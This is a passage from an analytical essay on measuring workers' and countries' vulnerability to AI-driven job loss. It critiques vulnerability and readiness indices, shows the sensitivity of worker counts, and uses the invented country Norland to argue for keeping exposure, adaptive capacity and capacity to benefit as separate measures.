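For secretaries, this gives √(0.86 × 0.59) = 0.71. Marketing managers have almost the same exposure, 0.60, but their adaptive capacity is 1.00, so their score is √(0 × 0.60) = 0.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Vulnerability score | Workers |
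|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 53,000 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.5 million |
| Web developers | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 79,000 |
| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 385,000 |

*Exposure, adaptive capacity and employment from Manning and Aguirre. The vulnerability scores apply their formula to the rounded figures.*

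Adaptive capacity is a ranking, and some occupation always comes top, so marketing managers' score of zero does not mean they would be unharmed. If a financial crash halved every American's savings, the ranking would hardly change and marketing managers would still score zero.

The score is also inconsistent with the count of 6.1 million. Interpreters have a higher vulnerability score than secretaries, but they aren't in the 6.1 million because their adaptive capacity of 0.29 is just above the bottom quarter. Manning and Aguirre use the score only to shade the dots on a chart, and it isn't suitable for much else.

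### Why the count moves

Manning and Aguirre also published the study as a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. The chapter covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce, and they find 3.3 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity, or 2.5% of workers, compared with 4.2% in the working paper. The reassuring result, that most highly exposed workers have above-median adaptive capacity, hardly changes. Their share is about 69% in the chapter and 71% in the working paper.

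The smaller group is less stable because a few large occupations are close to the cutoff. With the working paper's figures, lowering the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.20 would exclude general office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents, and cut the count from 6.1 million to 2.3 million. Raising it to 0.30 would add receptionists and others, and increase the count to about 7.4 million. Workers just below 0.25 are not in a meaningfully different situation from those just above it, so the finding that clerical workers are the main concern is much more reliable than any particular count of them.

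The list of occupations has also changed. Papanikolaou describes customer service workers as one of the main vulnerable groups in the September 2025 draft, but none of the ten occupations in the January 2026 version is in customer service.

The choice of exposure measure also affects which workers count as exposed. In the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5. In the version of the newer index that Mouchel and colleagues calibrated to Claude use, the figure is 0.5%, because exposure shifts towards legal and financial work. They warn that a programme for exposed workers based on this version would spend more of its money on the better paid. Checking adaptive capacity as well would help a government avoid this.

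### Poor workers in rich occupations

Each occupation gets one adaptive capacity score, although its workers can be in very different situations. In an example from Manning and colleagues, a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries gets the same high score as a 56-year-old in the same job who has spent a whole career at one small IT company in a smaller market.

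If one in ten of the 26.5 million better-placed workers had no savings and few other options, another 2.65 million people would be in trouble, about 43% more than the official 6.1 million. Nobody can tell from occupational averages whether the true share is one in ten, and a government that used the index to decide who gets help would miss all of these workers. Some of the averages are also unreliable, because an occupation needs only 15 people in the wealth survey to be included. Manning and Aguirre had no skill ratings for about 15% of occupations and estimated them from similar ones.

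It isn't clear that highly paid workers recover best from technological change. *AI versus the China Shock*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, makes the optimistic case by comparing AI with the surge of Chinese imports that destroyed many American factory jobs from the 1990s. Low-paid workers in the affected industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over the following 16 years, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. EIG expects workers exposed to AI to cope better than those factory workers did because they are better educated and better paid.

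Papanikolaou cites less comforting evidence from a study he co-wrote (Kogan et al., 2023), which followed individual American workers from 1980 to 2010. When technology raised demand for an occupation, newcomers earned more, but people already in the job often lost income. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than others in their occupation, probably because the skills behind their higher pay didn't transfer.

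The technology study is the better guide to AI. Chinese imports closed furniture factories, but an accountant at one of them could do the same work at a hospital, whereas AI could reduce the value of the accounting itself. The study also suggests that people in jobs labelled "augmentation" may need help adjusting, even if the number of those jobs grows.

### When many occupations shrink at once

Most of the layoff studies cover local events, such as plant closures, after which related jobs still exist elsewhere. Manning and colleagues say the index may therefore work best when few people lose their jobs at the same time. If AI affects a whole cluster of related occupations, the number of jobs available may matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

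The transferability score is especially likely to overstate workers' ability to adjust. A secretary's skills are close to those of a receptionist, an office clerk and a payroll clerk, but all of these occupations are in the most exposed quarter. The formula adjusts for the government's growth forecasts, but not for whether AI could also do the new job. Manning and Aguirre add that a large move of clerks into child care could change the prospects of workers there too, although AI can do little of their work.

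Similar skills may not be enough to get a new job. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Around 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate, but workers would face these credential requirements at either end of the range.

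EIG doesn't expect a shock on this scale. Data centres take years to build, which slows adoption, and the places most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, whereas the areas hit hardest by Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average. Interest rate cuts also work better against job losses spread across a country than against losses in a few towns. These are good reasons to expect most places to cope, but they are less reassuring for clerks, whose occupation could decline everywhere.

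### Similar measures elsewhere

Comparable indices for other countries are hard to find. The *UK AI Job Vulnerability Dashboard*, a personal project, applies the American method to Britain using three of its four components. It has no data on the fourth, liquid wealth, which contributes most to the American result. Its age data cover only broad groups of occupations, so every job within a group gets the same age figure.

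In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) separate jobs that are more exposed to AI and less complementary with it from other jobs. This split, which is close to the IMF's, describes what AI might do to a job but not how the worker would manage afterwards. Employment in Canada generally grew in every group between November 2022 and December 2025, so there has been little displacement on which to test a measure of adjustment.

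### What exposed workers have done

The best test of an adaptive capacity index would be to follow workers who lost their jobs to AI and see whether those with high scores recovered faster. Manning and Aguirre haven't done this, and the available evidence covers only part of the question.

Retraining seems to help workers in exposed occupations. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million periods of publicly funded job training in the United States between 2012 and 2023. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 by 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations. Employers were unusually short of staff in 2022, so the gains might be smaller in a weaker job market.

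Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reports that graduates in AI-exposed subjects are taking lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. Layoff studies miss these graduates because they were never hired for the jobs that AI might have taken.

Call centres give the clearest view of where workers go. The workforce data company Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls from 2009 until then. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

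Better jobs exist in those countries, but few call-centre workers get them. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures cover only people who found new work, some of whom may have left by choice, so outcomes across all workers who lose call-centre jobs are probably worse. The figures are also consistent with the concern about transferable skills, because the jobs these workers can most easily get are often ones that AI could do too.

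A shrinking occupation can still offer many openings. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5% between 2024 and 2034 but also expects about 341,700 openings a year as people retire or change occupation. A laid-off representative may therefore find the same work again, at least while the decline stays slow.

Employment is still growing in the Philippines, where contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figure comes from the industry's own association, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026), and covers more than telephone work. This growth is compatible with the global decline, which began in high-income countries, and foreign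 companies may be sending more of their remaining work to Manila. Punongbayan cautions that some Filipino workers may have lost jobs while others found them, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

The wider Philippine outsourcing industry grew by 3.7% in 2025. Its original target of 2.5 million workers by 2028 would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, and its new best case of 2.14 million requires about 4%. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan. He is more worried about new recruits, because if AI takes over the simple calls they learn on, fewer of them will gain the experience they need for harder ones.

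## Ways to keep the measures distinct

The Philippines, where outsourcing firms are still hiring, does badly in some AI rankings. In February 2026, Capital Economics, a London research firm, ranked it 43rd of 47 countries for its ability to capitalise on AI, with a score of 21 out of 100. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026) presents this as a growing risk to the outsourcing industry.

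AI may threaten call center jobs in Manila, but a score for the ability to gain from AI can't measure that risk. Many of the industry's clients are foreign companies, and the number of calls that people in Manila answer depends largely on how those companies use AI. Estimating the risk would require a count of the jobs that AI could replace, along with data on workers' savings, benefits and other job options to estimate how they would cope.

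Index makers could keep these quantities apart by following four steps:

1. Name the outcome that each measure should predict.
2. Place each indicator by asking which outcome would change if that indicator alone changed.
3. If an indicator affects several outcomes, include it in each measure with its own sign and weight, and never add the measures together.
4. Publish the measures side by side, with the range each one takes under other reasonable choices.

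### Naming the outcomes

Norland has three million clerks, excellent broadband and three months of unemployment benefits. Its statistics office wants to publish a profile of the country.

Capacity to benefit should predict adoption and output, so the office estimates the share of firms that will be producing more per hour with AI in three years. It compares firms within the same industry, because countries with more office work use more AI regardless of their other conditions. Using Microsoft's adoption figures, Murugan and colleagues found that countries whose exposure score is 0.10 higher have about 203 more AI users per 1,000 people of working age. If Norland measured capacity to benefit by counting AI users, its three million clerks would raise its score, although they also account for most of its exposure to harm.

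A measure of exposure to harm should predict lost jobs and earnings. The office estimates how many clerical jobs AI could eliminate over ten years, without counting benefits, retraining or new jobs elsewhere.

A measure of adaptive capacity should predict recovery after a loss. For a laid-off clerk, the office estimates how much of her old pay she would receive from benefits and any new job in the year after the layoff. Since the estimate covers only people who have lost a job, it doesn't depend on how many clerks Norland has, unless so many lose their jobs at once that they compete for the same vacancies.

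The results are a percentage of firms, a number of jobs and a share of pay. Nobody can average them without rescaling first, which makes it harder to combine them by accident.

### Placing the indicators

The second step concerns causes, and correlations across countries can give the wrong answer. Rich countries tend to have both fast broadband and generous benefits, so broadband may appear to affect how laid-off workers fare. But if Norland doubled its broadband speeds and left its benefits unchanged, a laid-off clerk would still run out of money after three months.

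The table shows how Norland's office might fill in its estimates.

| If only this changed | Firms gaining from AI | Clerical jobs at risk | Share of old pay received in the year after a layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law makes firms send invoices electronically | +5 points | +60,000 | 0 |
| Another 10% of workers learn digital skills | +4 points | +20,000 | +3 points |
| Benefits last twelve months instead of three | 0 | 0 | +8 points |
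| 300,000 fewer people work as clerks | 0 | −75,000 | 0 |
| The government publishes an AI strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Invented figures for Norland.*

Electronic invoices, like internet access in Sudland, help firms use AI and also make it easier to replace billing clerks. Digital skills affect all three outcomes, including the jobs at risk, because firms introduce new software sooner when their staff can use it, even if it replaces some of those staff. An AI strategy changes nothing until somebody funds it, so the office drops it from the profile.

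The figure for longer benefits comes from a typical case. A laid-off clerk is out of work for six months, then takes a job at 80% of her old pay. In the first year, her benefits, a third of her old pay for three months, are worth one month of that pay, and her new wages are worth 4.8 months, for a total of 48% of a year's old pay. If benefits lasted twelve months, she would collect them until she started the new job, which would add another month's pay and raise the total to 57%.

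Several of the zeros are guesses. Workers with better benefits might resist new software less, which would speed up adoption, or they might take longer to find a job. Where the evidence is this weak, the office can leave the effect out of its main estimate and include it in the range.

Each number in a column is an estimate of an effect, and later data can correct it if it is wrong. But no study can determine how many extra firms using AI would make up for 60,000 lost jobs, because the answer depends on what people value. This is the main reason to weight indicators within a measure but not add the measures together.

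The data used to fit a measure can also mix quantities. For example, Mouchel and colleagues fitted an exposure index to Claude usage, which brings adoption into a measure of what AI can do. They recommend the unadjusted version for describing capability, and they decline to call either version definitive.

### Norland's profile

| Measure | Middle estimate | Range | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
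| Capacity to benefit: firms gaining from AI in three years | 45% | 30%–60% | Whether light use of chatbots counts |
| Exposure to harm: clerical jobs AI could eliminate in ten years | 750,000 | 300,000–1.2 million | How much demand and new work grow |
| Adaptive capacity: share of old pay received in the year after a layoff | 48% | 8%–68% | How soon the clerk finds a job |

*Invented figures.*

The office estimates job losses by assuming that every clerk's work resembles that of the insurer's claims clerks, who spend 40% of their hours typing. If demand doesn't grow, 40% of the three million jobs are lost. If demand grows by a quarter, 25% are lost, and if new checking work also appears, 10% are lost. Faster growth could reduce the losses further. The low figure for pay is for a clerk who finds no work all year, and the high figure is for one who finds a job after three months.

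Mouchel and colleagues advise anyone publishing an exposure index for policy use to state the choices behind it and report the main numbers under plausible alternatives. They also want readers to be able to inspect individual judgements and the index to be cheap enough to recalculate regularly.

Norland's labour minister can act on these estimates despite their wide ranges. Even in the best case shown, 300,000 clerks lose their jobs and each loses about a third of a year's pay, so the case for longer benefits holds whichever job estimate is right. The cost of those benefits depends on the estimate, so the minister can give the finance ministry a low and a high figure.

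### Charts, dashboards and scorecards

Some publishers already show two scores instead of one. BCG plots readiness against exposure, and ND-GAIN plots readiness against vulnerability. Such a chart keeps the quantities separate only if each axis measures just one of them, as this comparison of Norland with an invented neighbour shows.

| | Norland | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to benefit | 0.90 | 0.20 |
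| Adaptive capacity | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **Readiness (average of the two)** | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| Jobs AI could automate | 30% | 10% |
| Jobs AI could augment | 10% | 30% |
| **Exposure (sum of the two)** | **40%** | **40%** |

*Invented figures.*

On a chart of readiness against exposure, the two countries sit at the same point, although Norland has three times as many jobs at risk and much less support for the people in them. Correcting only the exposure axis isn't enough. If it counted only the jobs that AI could automate, Norland would sit to the right of its neighbour, at 30% against 10%, but the two would still have the same readiness. Readers would conclude that Norland faces a bigger threat and is just as able to deal with it.

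Plotting adaptive capacity against exposure to harm would make a much better chart. Manning and Aguirre's chart of American occupations comes close, but its exposure axis doesn't separate gains from losses. Capacity to benefit would need its own chart.

Dashboards show several scores without combining them. *Who Can Change Course?* reports the IMF's preparedness scores for France, the United States and China alongside the OECD's index of AI policy, without merging them into a new national score. One reason to keep scores separate is that the weighting in composite indices may obscure important aspects of a country's AI capacity, as Haag (2026) argues in the Federal Reserve research note *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*. However, a dashboard does not separate measures already combined within a score. China's IMF score of 0.64, for example, averages broadband with social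 protection.

Levy Yeyati offers the most developed alternative. He would keep a conventional composite for comparing countries, rebuilt from components of existing indices, and add a scorecard, which he now calls the Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard. Every country would report on foundations such as electricity, digital skills and working institutions, and on its general ability to learn and to handle crises. Each would then choose from four modules covering innovation, economic transformation, social resilience and development. Governments, firms and civil society groups would set the weights together. The scorecard would not rank countries, and lenders would not tie money to the results, so governments would have less reason to raise their scores for their own sake.

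This design would put social resilience on its own track, which most indices don't do, but it would also let governments skip that track. Norland could choose innovation and economic transformation, report excellent results, and never mention that its unemployment benefits stop after three months. Support for people who lose their jobs should be among the foundations that every country reports.

The sample indicators also need work. Levy Yeyati describes them as illustrations for a pilot, and his list for inclusive AI includes women-led startups and audits of high-risk systems. One indicator is the share of social protection programmes that use AI responsibly to target payments or detect fraud. Norland could raise its score on this indicator by buying fraud-detection software, without extending any clerk's benefits. Another compares the jobs that AI creates with the jobs it displaces, which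 again nets gains against losses. None of the sample indicators measures how much unemployment benefits pay or how long they last.

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) is funding a pilot through a $600,000 project, which it approved on June 17, 2026, according to its *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026). DevelopmentAid's *Technical Assistance for the Design and Piloting* (2026) lists a $120,000 contract for the design and pilot as awarded. The project's stated objectives are to diagnose national AI ecosystems, find the obstacles to developing and adopting AI, and keep governments informed about frontier AI, with no mention of displaced workers. The pilot may therefore measure capacity to benefit well but leave out the social resilience that made the original proposal unusual.

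### Testing whether two measures differ

To check whether two tests with different names measure different things, psychologists typically look for *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that the measures differ. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests it should differ from.

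A 1930s test of social intelligence is a classic example of a measure that was not shown to be distinct. Three of its parts, covering memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of moods, correlated only weakly with one another (0.23 to 0.31). Each correlated at least as strongly (0.31 to 0.48) with the part of a general intelligence test that used a similar kind of task. The data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

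Campbell and Fiske's method requires at least two quantities and at least two ways of measuring each one. They set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same quantity, made with different methods, should correlate well.
- They should correlate better than measures of different quantities made with different methods.
- They should also correlate better than measures of different quantities made with the same method.
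- The pattern of correlations among the quantities should look similar whichever method is used.

An index maker could measure capacity to benefit and adaptive capacity with official statistics and again with a survey of business executives. The results might look like this:

| Scores compared | Correlation across countries |
|---|---|
| Capacity to benefit: statistics and survey | 0.60 |
| Adaptive capacity: statistics and survey | 0.50 |
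| One quantity from statistics, the other from the survey | 0.40 |
| Both quantities from statistics | 0.45 |
| Both quantities from the survey | 0.85 |

*Invented figures.*

The statistics pass because each quantity agrees better with the survey's score for it than with the other quantity. The survey fails because its two scores agree far more with each other than with the statistics. This is probably a halo effect, in which executives who like a country rate everything in it highly. Campbell and Fiske cite an early study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. The IMF's retraining indicator comes from an opinion survey, so it could have the same problem. Checking the fourth requirement would take a third quantity, such as exposure to harm, because two quantities produce only one correlation per method.

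The correlations Levy Yeyati published are not enough to run the full test on today's readiness indices. He compares parts of indices on the same theme, such as one index's skills score with another's, but never a skills score with a governance score. One warning sign is that the human capital parts of the IMF and Oxford indices correlate at 0.78, while the complete indices, which he says measure different things, correlate at 0.93. Totals usually correlate more strongly than their parts because errors cancel out, so this alone doesn't show that the indices measure the same thing.

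Measurement error can also make two measures look more different than they are. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) therefore defines discriminant validity by the correlation between two measures after correcting for this error. The simplest correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which rate each measure's consistency from 0 to 1. If two scores correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.87. Rönkkö and Cho treat the result as a matter of degree, whereas all the studies they reviewed gave a yes-or-no answer.

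### Holding income fixed

Two measures may correlate only because rich countries do well on both. A partial correlation shows how closely they move together among countries with the same income:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ᵧ × r₂ᵧ) / √((1 − r₁ᵧ²) × (1 − r₂ᵧ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two measures, and r₁ᵧ and r₂ᵧ are their correlations with income. The IMF and Oxford indices correlate at 0.93. If each correlates with income at 0.85, the result is:

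(0.93 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.2075 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.75

Income would explain part of the agreement between the two indices, but they would still be strongly correlated among equally rich countries. That fits the earlier evidence that both mostly measure the ability to adopt AI.

The partial correlation depends heavily on the assumed value of 0.85. *Global Automation Atlas* puts the IMF index's correlation with income at 0.91. If Oxford's were the same, the partial correlation would fall to 0.59. In Levy Yeyati's data, by contrast, income and a marker for Latin America together explain only 43% of the variation in the IMF index and 39% in Oxford's, which would put the partial correlation at about 0.88. The two sources are hard to reconcile, but Levy Yeyati's figures are less reliable because his data show signs of duplicate countries. Anyone with both sets of scores could quickly calculate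 the partial correlation directly.

The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, by Pierre Mandon, uses a version of this method. It compares each country's IMF score with the score predicted by its economic complexity, which describes how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are. Twenty-four countries score higher than predicted, including Singapore, India and Rwanda, the only low-income country among them. The United States scores about as well as predicted.

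Mandon goes too far in attributing the extra points to deliberate policy, because they also contain measurement errors and anything else that complexity leaves out. Comparing countries with their peers is still a good idea, but would work better on separate measures. Norland could easily count as an overperformer on the IMF index because of its broadband, and its minister would learn nothing about the country's benefits from AI.

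### Predicting what happens later

A low partial correlation doesn't prove that either measure is any good. If the office assigned every country a random adaptive capacity score, the scores would correlate with nothing. Each measure also has to predict its own outcome, tested on data collected after the office publishes the scores. It should predict that outcome better than income or the other two measures do. If broadband predicted the recovery of laid-off workers as well as the adaptive capacity score did, the score would add nothing.

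The few tests of national scores so far cover adoption, not recovery. Murugan and colleagues' exposure scores explained almost nothing about adoption beyond what income and the white-collar share already explained. *Global Automation Atlas* controlled for income, internet use and region, and found that more exposed countries did not use AI more per person (correlations of −0.12 and −0.16), but that a larger share of their AI use was for work (correlations of about 0.5). Exposure may therefore be a better indicator of what people do with AI than of how much they use it.

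Adoption data can be hard to interpret. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in richer countries use Claude more, and the likely reasons it lists include infrastructure and the mix of jobs, but also regulation, trust in AI and connections to Silicon Valley. Low Claude use could mean that people in a country can't use AI, or that they use a different chatbot. A fair test would combine several companies' data, as Murugan and colleagues did.

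### Objections

The measures should stay separate, even though they share so many causes that the separation can seem artificial. Schooling helps a country adopt AI and helps its workers find new jobs, so a country with good schools will tend to do well on both measures. But a government can act on one cause at a time. If Norland extended its unemployment benefits and changed nothing else, only one column of its profile would change. When a cause affects several measures, its indicator can be included in each of them.

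If digital skills enter all three measures, the measures will correlate partly because the office built them that way. The office should therefore repeat the tests without the shared indicators. If two measures still correlate at nearly 1 among similar countries after correcting for measurement error, the office should say that publishing separate national rankings for them would be pointless.

Poor countries often lack the data for one good measure, let alone three. Index makers usually fill the gaps with estimates from similar countries or from income, which makes all the measures follow income and look more alike than they are. Reporting a profile instead of an average avoids this, because gaps can be left blank. The outcomes may need to change too. Where most people work for themselves or in tiny businesses, few are formally laid off, so a survey of how household income recovers after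 someone loses work would be more useful than layoff data. Poor countries can also drop out of the tests. The Anthropic report, for example, charts only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample. For some countries, a realistic range would cover almost the whole scale, which is frustrating for a ministry but better than a precise score estimated from GDP.

Users may also combine the scores even if the publisher keeps them separate. The Philippine headline suggests that they will, since the Capital Economics index was about gains and the newspaper still took it as a warning about jobs. Publishers can make this less likely by using different units, avoiding words like "preparedness" that suggest protection, and stating next to each score what it leaves out. Anyone who still adds a percentage of firms to a number of lost jobs will at least have to choose weights, which others can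 then dispute.

### When a decision needs one figure

Sometimes a single figure is unavoidable. Norland's parliament has to vote for or against the electronic invoice law, so it needs to compare the gains with the losses, as in any cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose the law would bring firms, customers and taxpayers €1.2 billion in its first year, after the state has paid the clerks' benefits. In the worst case, all 60,000 clerks at risk lose their jobs at once. Each earned €30,000 a year and receives 48% of that in the following year, so together they lose about €930 million. If a euro counts the same whoever gains or loses it, the law has a net benefit of about €270 million.

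Many people would object that losing half a year's pay hurts a clerk more than a slightly cheaper insurance policy helps each of several million customers. If parliament counts each euro a clerk loses as €1.50, the loss rises to about €1.4 billion and exceeds the law's benefits by roughly €200 million. Losses and benefits are equal when each euro a clerk loses counts as about €1.30. The statistics office can publish that figure, and members of parliament can decide whether a clerk's euro should count for more or less.

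The office could do this calculation only because it had kept the number of jobs and the share of pay separate. The separate figures also give parliament a third option, which is to use €930 million of the gains to compensate the clerks in full. That would leave €270 million, whatever weight its members prefer.
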